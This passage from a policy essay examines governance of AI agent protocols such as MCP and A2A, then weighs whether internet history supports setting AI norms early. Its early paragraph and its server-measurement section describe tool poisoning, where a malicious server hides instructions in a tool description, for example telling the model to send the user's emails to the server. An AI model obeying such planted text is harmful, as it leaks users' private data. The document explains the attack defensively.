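MCP is also still easy to change. Until July 2026, an assistant had to open a session with a remote server before it could use a tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a version that dropped sessions and broke compatibility with existing software. Developers had ten weeks to test it. Nobody could make a comparable change to TCP today. The project says it doesn't intend to break compatibility regularly, and it now keeps any feature for at least a year after marking it for removal. Major security changes will therefore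 be easiest to make in the next few years.

Some of the worst risks are unrelated to the protocol's age. The model reads each tool's description as text, so a malicious server can hide instructions there, an attack known as tool poisoning. The description of a weather tool, for example, could contain an instruction to send the server the user's recent emails. Encryption doesn't help, because the description really does come from the server. A good record doesn't guarantee safety either. An unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark behaved normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. Bucknall and colleagues accept that nobody yet has a robust defence against instructions hidden in text, and that frequent model updates could make the problem better or worse.

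### Who decides what goes into MCP

The second conclusion is that a few people and companies control the protocols. Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many widely used open-source projects. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026.

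The foundation and the protocol have separate rules. The foundation's governing board controls its budget and decides which projects to accept. Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are "platinum" members, and each appoints one board member. According to Agentic AI Foundation, platinum membership costs $350,000 and is no longer available, because the charter allows only eight. The "gold" members, who pay $200,000, together elect one board member, and the remaining members have no seat. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) reports that the foundation had 247 members in August 2026, so 239 share a single seat or have none.

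Under the governance rules of Model Context Protocol (MCP), two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and six core maintainers make decisions about the specification. They hold their posts as individuals and no company has a reserved seat, so a platinum membership doesn't give a company a vote. But Bucknall and colleagues found that all of the maintainers worked for one of the eight platinum companies. Some also hold posts in the foundation. Nick Cooper of OpenAI, for example, is a core maintainer and a board member.

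| Body | How leaders are chosen | How others can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | A committee of ten volunteers, drawn by lot, appoints most of them, usually for two years | Twenty eligible participants can petition for a recall committee, also drawn by lot |
| MCP | Lead maintainers hold their posts for life; they appoint the core maintainers | Lead maintainers can remove core maintainers; contributors can remove neither |
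| Agentic AI Foundation's board | Eight companies appoint one member each; gold members elect one | The wider community has no means of doing so |

The lead maintainers can veto any decision by the other maintainers, and only they can propose changes to the governance rules. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that any move towards more accountability depends on these two people. That is true of starting a reform, but passing one also requires approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers, whom the lead maintainers choose, and from a Linux Foundation company. The lead maintainers are appointed for life but can step down, as Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's inventors, already has.

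The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project says it keeps its core group small so that the design stays coherent as the project grows. Anyone can propose a change or join a working group, and the maintainers must record their decisions and the supporting discussions where other maintainers can read them. The licence allows contributors who dislike the result to copy the specification and develop their own version. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a rival version could succeed, since the companies whose support it would need already back MCP.

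The IETF isn't a perfect model either, since a few large companies employ many of its most active participants. Bucknall and colleagues make a stronger comparison with the foundations behind the cloud software Kubernetes and the AI toolkit PyTorch, which are also under the Linux Foundation and where similar companies work on similar kinds of software. Both foundations give silver members some board seats, and neither limits the number of platinum members. Kubernetes contributors elect their steering committee for two-year terms. PyTorch has lead maintainers much like MCP's, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove them.

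Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed the Agentic AI Foundation's first projects, can also each veto changes to its charter during a three-year "startup period". Bucknall and colleagues worry that the leaders could favour their employers' products or delay a security measure their employers found inconvenient, and that nobody outside the group could remove them for it. They don't accuse anyone of abusing these powers.

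Governments and standards bodies have also started work on agents. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, which has so far produced a paper on identity and authorisation and a request for comments on security. The International Telecommunication Union and a Chinese government research academy are developing standards too. At the IETF, a working group set up in 2025 is designing a way for bots and agents to sign their requests to websites. The World Wide Web Consortium has community groups on agents, though these can't issue formal standards. MCP already relies on standards from both bodies, including the IETF's OAuth. Bucknall and colleagues warn that formal processes may be too slow to keep up with the companies.

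### Where the servers run

Traffic on an open protocol can still pass through very few companies, as the web's hosting market shows. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, measured this concentration for remote MCP servers, which assistants reach over the internet. The sample included all 29 remote servers in MCP's official registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial directory that also hosts servers. The Smithery servers were those ranked 1 to 50, 201 to 250 and 1,001 to 1,050 by use.

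Of the 179 servers, 76 accepted a connection within five seconds, and 65 of those were on Cloudflare's network. This gives a concentration index of 0.736 out of a maximum of 1, roughly twice Thailand's score for website hosting.

Most of this concentration comes from the choice of sample. Smithery supplied 56 of the 76 servers, all under one domain. If all 56 run through Cloudflare, as the shared domain suggests, then only 9 of the 20 servers from the official registry do. The other 11 are spread over five networks, three with 3 servers each and two with 1 each. The index for the official servers alone would then be (81 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 1 + 1) ÷ 400 = 0.275, or 2,750 points. That still counts as highly concentrated, but it is based on only 20 servers, and researchers had found more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026.

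The study leaves out servers inside companies and on users' own computers, and it counts an unused server the same as a popular one. Its date is also uncertain. Sohail gives June 2025, but the official registry didn't open until that September, so at least some of the data must be later.

Sohail tried to scan the servers' tool descriptions for hidden instructions, an attack known as tool poisoning, but 63 of the 76 servers required a login and six others failed to connect properly. The scanner found nothing wrong with the remaining seven, which is too few to show how common tool poisoning is. Smithery requires a login for all its servers, which keeps out independent inspectors as well as intruders. Sohail suggests a public, tamper-proof log of tool descriptions, similar to the logs that already record website certificates, so that anyone could check a description without logging in.

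### What changes when companies write the protocols

Competing companies designed MCP and A2A to make their own AI products more useful, whereas the internet's publicly funded designers had no product to sell. Those designers also neglected security, so commercial pressure alone doesn't explain weak security. Companies have some incentive to prevent break-ins because their customers will complain about them, but they also gain from rapid adoption, and much of the harm from a malicious server falls on users.

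Identity is already getting more attention than it did on the early internet. The first stable version of A2A, released in March 2026, lets an organisation sign its agent's card so others can check who published it. But a signature doesn't prove that the agent will behave well or that a particular customer has authorised it to spend money.

MCP's July 2026 version addressed a different weakness, which arises because an assistant may connect to dozens of servers that use different login services. A malicious service could trick the assistant into handing over a code that a legitimate one had issued. An IETF standard, RFC 9207, prevents this by having each login service include its name in its reply. Assistants must now check the name if it is present, but they still accept replies without one because many services don't send it yet. A later version is expected to reject those replies. The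 maintainers had to phase in this security check even though the protocol was less than two years old.

The web's designers left out payment, but agent developers had several competing payment systems within a year of MCP's release. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the customer digitally signs a statement of what the agent may buy, so the shop and the card company can check who approved a purchase. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released a rival protocol the same month. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had already released x402, which uses the web's old "payment required" code.

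Agents are therefore unlikely to depend on advertising for lack of a way to pay. A more likely problem is that each popular assistant will favour its maker's payment system, forcing shops to support several or lose customers. Payment companies recognise the stakes. American Express, JPMorgan Chase and Global Payments joined the Agentic AI Foundation as gold members in February 2026, Stripe in May and Visa in August, although they all share one board seat. Block, which owns the payments business Square, has its own seat.

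### The case for speed and working code

Companies can defend moving fast by pointing to TCP/IP's victory over the slower OSI committees. In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Vint Cerf and Mallik Tatipamula attribute TCP/IP's success to its being light, practical and easy to deploy. MCP's rules similarly favour running code. Since July 2026, a proposed change to the standard can't become final until the project has a test of whether software follows it.

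This approach has also won support from competitors. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, four months after its rival released it, and IBM merged its own agent protocol into A2A that August. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), though automated systems probably account for many of these downloads. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the foundation grew from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 in about eight months. A formal standards body would probably not have finished agreeing on requirements in that time.

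Early internet governance was also less democratic than today's IETF. ARPA controlled TCP/IP at first, and the IETF began choosing its leaders through a committee of volunteers only after the revolt of 1992. TCP/IP was 18 years old by then, whereas MCP is two. On this view, a small group can lead a protocol while it is new and share power later.

But the internet was tiny while a small group ran it, and it took about 20 years to reach as many hosts as MCP had potential servers after 15 months. There is therefore much less time to change MCP's governance before large numbers of people depend on it. Cerf and Tatipamula consider neutral control one of the internet's most important lessons, and call for an "IETF for AI". They write that no government controlled TCP/IP, which overlooks ARPA's early role, but no company that sold products based on TCP/IP ever had the final say over it.

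QUIC is a closer precedent, because it too began at one company. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) draws this comparison and warns that if companies' own agent protocols dominate too early, their limitations could be hard to remove. But when Google took QUIC to the IETF, its engineers had to persuade people whom Google didn't employ and couldn't remove. MCP's outside contributors can argue just as freely, but the lead maintainers can overrule them. The founding companies' veto over the foundation's charter should expire around the end of 2028, while MCP's rules set no end date for the lead maintainers' veto.

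## Does the internet's history support setting AI norms early?

The advice to fix agent protocols while they are young is one case of a broader argument. It holds that AI's technical community should set norms for the whole field now, before companies and governments have too much to lose by following them. The early internet is the usual precedent. The argument has five premises:

1. The internet's engineers could set norms because little money or power was at stake.
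2. The norms they set early shaped what the internet became.
3. Norms that people proposed later, when more was at stake, mostly failed.
4. AI is still at a stage when norms are cheap to set.
5. AI's technical community is able to set them.

If all five premises are true, AI researchers should agree on norms soon and not wait for legislators. The three premises about the internet are roughly right, though each leaves something out, and the two about AI are weaker.

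### Low stakes and a sponsor with nothing to sell

David Clark remembers the people who designed the internet in the 1970s as "just twelve dudes in a room". According to Woods, Clark says outsiders left them alone because hardly anyone cared. But the National Security Agency had a representative in the room, and the Defense Department paid for the work. So the engineers had a powerful sponsor that usually chose not to interfere, although it did impose TCP/IP.

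In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher with long experience of internet governance, argues that the internet had the right time, place and people, a combination too unusual to repeat. The US government wanted to hand over the lists of names and addresses, and experienced engineers were ready to run them. Each domain name also needs a single owner, so ICANN's system could charge for names and pay for its own meetings. AI has no such list, and Mok doubts that anyone sane wants "one world, one AI".

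One reply is that the sponsor's patience depended on the low stakes. ARPA wanted a research network and had no customers to keep, so it could leave most of the design to the engineers. Once domain names had become valuable, the US government stopped Jon Postel from moving the root. Low stakes therefore explain much of the engineers' freedom, but it also helped that their sponsor had no product to sell, whereas researchers at the leading AI companies work for sponsors with products to sell.

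### Early choices and the Collingridge dilemma

Some of the internet's early choices clearly lasted, including the Internet Protocol and the failure to provide for payment or identity. Clark thinks AI's designers face the identity problem again. They need to decide how people will recognise an AI agent, and whether someone it harms can sue.

One objection is that the early choices that lasted best were the ones engineers built into protocols. End-to-end design depended more on people's restraint, and it lost much of its influence once the network became commercial. Early laws can last too. On the day John Perry Barlow wrote his declaration, the United States enacted Section 230, which gives internet platforms broad immunity for what their users post. Congress meant it to protect a young industry, and it still protects companies worth trillions of dollars. Digital Watch's *How early internet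 choices shaped today’s AI* summarises Jovan Kurbalija's argument that AI companies now benefit from the same habit of exempting technology from ordinary liability. His argument is stronger about the habit than about the statute, because courts haven't settled whether Section 230 covers text that a model writes itself, and two of the lawmakers who wrote it say it doesn't.

So early choices did shape the internet, but the people who made them couldn't tell which ones would turn out badly. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Vermeer illustrates the dilemma with the domain name system,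 which might have been harder for authoritarian governments to censor if its designers had built it differently. They published it in 1983, before any country had a national firewall.

Suppose a new technology could cause any of ten harms and one of them will eventually happen, but nobody knows which. A safeguard against any one harm costs $1 million to add now or $100 million once the technology is in wide use. Each safeguard also rules out some good uses, which costs another $15 million. Adding all ten now costs $10 million plus $150 million in lost uses, or $160 million in total. Waiting to see which harm occurs and then adding one safeguard costs $115 million. Waiting is therefore cheaper if the harm does less than $45 million of damage before the safeguard is added.

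Collingridge himself advised keeping technologies easy to change. If $20 million spent at the start reduced the cost of each late safeguard from $100 million to $30 million, waiting would cost $65 million plus the damage, much less than adding every safeguard now. The Model Context Protocol still has this flexibility, which the internet's protocols lost as middleboxes spread. For a protocol, flexibility may matter more than any particular early rule.

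The dilemma already affects AI policy. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warned governments that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. But AI has one advantage over the early internet, because its designers know more about what could go wrong, although they disagree about how likely it is. Vermeer points out that the internet's designers foresaw few dangers to human safety, while people have worried about AI's dangers from the beginning.

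### Norms that arrived late

Browser makers ignored the cookie rule in 1997, which fits the claim that late norms mostly fail. But web encryption and the blocking of third-party cookies in Safari and Firefox both took hold after the web had become a huge business.

A defender of the argument can point out that these late norms succeeded only because browser makers wanted them and could enforce them. But early norms needed the same kind of support once the stakes rose, so timing matters less. Even if Netscape had turned off third-party cookies at the start, it would have had to keep them off once it had customers who wanted advertising.

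### Vermeer's four technologies

One technology is weak evidence for a general rule. Vermeer compares the internet with three other technologies and rates each on features that affect how people can govern it. His ratings for genetic engineering describe the field in the 1970s.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
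| Has both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Involves physical things that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Genetic engineering is the best precedent for a technical community acting early. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and worried that the resulting microbes might cause cancer. They voluntarily paused some experiments, and university and industry laboratories all observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists, officials and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume the research under restrictions, which American guidelines soon adopted. The National Institutes of Health paid for much of the work and could withhold funding from laboratories that broke the rules.

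Vermeer attributes this success to a small community that agreed on the risks and kept to narrow technical questions. Scientists had more trouble with CRISPR, a later technique that can make heritable changes to the DNA of human embryos. More groups had an interest in it, more money was involved and the disagreements were partly ethical. Scientists called for a moratorium in 2015, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced that he had produced the first genetically edited babies. Some colleagues knew of his work and didn't stop him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

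AI looks more like the second case. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Developers and many of the letter's signatories ignored it. Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to work until there is a consensus on the risks. He thinks a serious accident might create one, but a pause would still need trusted organisations to turn that consensus into rules.

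Nuclear technology shows how much physical control can strengthen a norm. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, largely because governments can monitor uranium, weapons tests and missiles more easily than knowledge. Vermeer uses encryption as a warning about technology that lacks such physical control, because the US government could not stop encryption software from spreading and antagonized people by trying.

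He therefore suggests a different model for each kind of AI. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that can be monitored, governments could copy parts of the nuclear system. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, something like the institutions that govern genetic engineering may work better. He recommends the internet's model, in which private groups govern by consensus, only for AI that poses minimal risks. He writes that anyone who wants to use it more widely needs to explain how it would deal with serious dangers and with rivals who don't share its norms.

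Vermeer's rule is sensible, but the Collingridge dilemma makes it hard to apply. The "no" for the internet's risks describes how the network looked at the start. The damage from later cyberattacks and fraud would change that answer to "yes". Policymakers who followed the rule in 1980 would have chosen the internet's model because nobody could yet see the risks. The same could happen with a kind of AI that looks harmless now.

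### Is AI still at the cheap stage?

Far more money is at stake in AI than was at stake in the early internet. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips. The people who best understand the strongest models mostly work for the companies that build them, whereas public money paid for most of the early internet's engineering.

Governments are competing too. Brookings sees a widening divide between the United States and China after the AI summits of 2026. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses contract records that The Intercept obtained by suing to show a close relationship between the US military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The White House also temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on security grounds. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis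 issues call to action* mentions the ban and reports that in July 2026 Hassabis proposed a federally supervised standards body to assess the most advanced models before companies can deploy them in the United States. The head of a leading AI laboratory was therefore asking for an institution with legal force rather than another voluntary norm.

Clark gives two reasons for thinking it isn't too late to set norms for AI. He doubts that AI will produce a single winner as social networks did, because friends don't all need to use the same assistant. He also sees governments responding to AI within a few years, whereas they took decades to respond to the internet. He thinks they have learned that they came to the internet too late and knew too little about it.

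Clark is right that assistants lack the network effects that helped Facebook. But economies of scale concentrated web hosting without strong network effects, and they could do the same in AI because training a leading model is enormously expensive. Assistants could also gain network effects if shops and software companies make their services work with only the most popular ones. In a market with several strong competitors, though, a company that follows a norm alone may lose business to one that doesn't. Google accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work after OpenAI and xAI had done so.

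Faster government action doesn't necessarily help norms either. The European Union adopted its AI Act less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Mok observes that the Trump administration then put competitiveness ahead of safeguards, and that countries hosting AI summits have become more interested in investment deals than in safety. In his view, AI governance began with heavy "corporate capture", a term people usually use for the end of a process.

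How much opportunity remains to set AI norms early seems to depend on the subject. The standards for identifying AI agents and limiting what they can do are still changing every few months, and few powerful groups would lose much from a secure design, but norms about military use already have powerful opponents.

### What happened to AI's early norms

AI researchers and companies have been setting norms for about a decade, so there is some direct evidence on whether they can. One of the first norms was open publication. When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. In its 2018 charter, it predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. In its March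 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, training data or computing power, citing both safety and competition. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to favour openness.

He may have been right. A norm of publishing everything makes sense for models that can do little harm, but much less sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon. The founders adopted the norm before they knew what their models would do, so dropping part of it could be a reasonable response to new information. But secrecy also protected OpenAI's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. OpenAI didn't abandon openness entirely. In August 2025, it released its first freely downloadable language models since GPT-2.

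Google's pledge on weapons is a clearer test, because the company published it and later deleted it. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Employees protested and several resigned. As Fortune (2026) recounts, Google then decided not to renew the contract. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) traces the company's AI principles to that outcry. In them, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

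- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Google called its AI principles "concrete standards", although it kept the right to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. On 4 February 2025 it removed its promises on weapons and surveillance, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In *Responsible AI*, Google cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

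Google took the next step 14 months later, signing a deal with the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). That same day, employees sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter urging him to refuse. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the letter had more than 600 signatures and that the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

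Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, had tried to stop the deal from inside. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes writing a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts and taking his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was in its own dispute with the Pentagon. But Turner writes that nobody at Google evaluated his framework, and that Hassabis insisted afterwards that the company's principles hadn't changed. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October over military contracts.

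Google's staff had much the same objections in 2018 and 2026, but the company's situation had changed. By 2026 its competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the government had shown that it would punish a refusal. Anthropic had kept ethical limits in its Pentagon contract, and in February the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google would therefore have risked more than one contract by refusing. Its earlier pledge had lasted nearly seven years, and for most of that time Google probably gave up little by keeping it.

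Part of the old norm may survive. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Next Web reports that, after an internal ethics review, Google also withdrew from a Pentagon contest to build technology for commanding drone swarms. So Google apparently still refuses to build certain weapons while selling general tools to the people who use such weapons. The Next Web doubts that this distinction means much on a classified network where the military can use those tools for any lawful purpose.

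Regular reporting has lasted better. By 2024 Google had published a report on its AI principles every year for five years, and it issued another in 2026. It kept reporting after it dropped its weapons pledge, which suggests that the company found describing its conduct easier than limiting it.

Model cards are a stronger example because they spread beyond one company. In 2018 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, saying what the model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish much longer versions with their main models, including results of safety tests. Compliance isn't perfect. Google, for example, published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, weeks after people had begun using the model. But the practice gave legislators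 something to copy, and in 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish similar reports. Publishing a card requires little of a developer and reassures its customers, which probably explains why this norm spread while the weapons pledge did not.

AI's technical community can therefore set norms, at least where employers don't object much. Employees won the argument over Project Maven in 2018, so they have some power even where money is involved. They lost in 2026 because the pledge was only a company policy, which managers could change.

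### Lessons from the UN's internet talks

Diplomats make their own argument from precedent. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations from outside government. The annual forum of WSIS, the UN's internet process, met in the same place that week.

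Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) make the most detailed comparison of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) and the UN's AI dialogue, in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They credit WSIS with bringing in civil society and linking digital policy to the needs of poorer countries, and think it was wise not to seek a global treaty or move standard-setting into the UN. Its main failure was that two decades of talks produced few concrete results, so they want the AI dialogue to obtain specific commitments and track whether governments and companies meet them. Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, had already recommended including civil society and poorer countries from the start.

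Their advice is partly in conflict, because WSIS avoided binding rules and then could not make anyone act. That mattered less for the internet than it would for AI. When governments failed to agree in Tunis, ICANN and the IETF kept running the network under procedures that outsiders could at least take part in. AI has no comparable bodies for most of the disputed questions, so if the UN doesn't address them, companies and the most powerful governments will settle them.

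In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) want the UN to go further and press for mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits. They praise the preparations, in which more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they note that the dialogue has no legal power to enforce anything and that the United States stayed away. Delegates also said little about military AI or domestic surveillance, the two subjects on which Google had just given up its formal pledge.

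The next session will test whether broad participation can lead to agreement. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair it in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must also arrange talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" before a UN review that September. The center's earlier essay, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), explains that admitting every country makes the forum legitimate but pushes any agreement towards what the least willing will accept.

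### Declaring norms, building them in and making them law

"Set norms early" can mean three different policies, and the internet's history doesn't support them equally.

The simplest way to set a norm is to declare it, as Google did in 2018. People can make a declaration quickly and revise it as they learn more, so it suits the uncertain stage that Collingridge described. It can also prepare the way for law, as model cards did in California. But the party that declares a norm can usually withdraw it. According to a United Nations transcript, the co-chair of a session in Geneva told delegates that "trust cannot be declared through principles alone".

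Building a norm into a protocol makes it harder to abandon, because anyone who departs from it may lose contact with everyone else. This approach has the best record on the internet, and it could work for AI agents. Their protocols could require each agent to prove who sent it and what it may spend. However, early mistakes become just as hard to remove, and many of the most important AI norms can't be built into a protocol. For example, software can't easily tell whether a general-purpose model is helping to plan a rescue or an airstrike.

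Law can cover such uses, and it can bind companies that never agreed to the norm. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* argues that companies' good-faith efforts shouldn't rule out binding requirements. Its example is an American programme for sharing information about cyberattacks. Many companies joined voluntarily, but few shared anything useful, partly because firms fear that disclosures will damage their reputation or lead to penalties. Aviation has done better with a system in which the MITRE Corporation collects reports from airlines and manufacturers and circulates them anonymously. Good rules therefore have to address companies' reasons for withholding information as well as require them to share it.

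Early law carries the greatest risk of locking in a mistake, as critics of Section 230 believe Congress did in 1996. Legislators can reduce that risk by giving a law an expiry date, which forces them to reconsider it once its effects are clearer. For military AI, law may also be the only limit left. The Pentagon's agreement with Google allows any lawful government purpose, so the military's use of the company's models now depends mainly on what the law forbids. If Congress wrote the limits that Google deleted into a statute, no company could remove them on its own.
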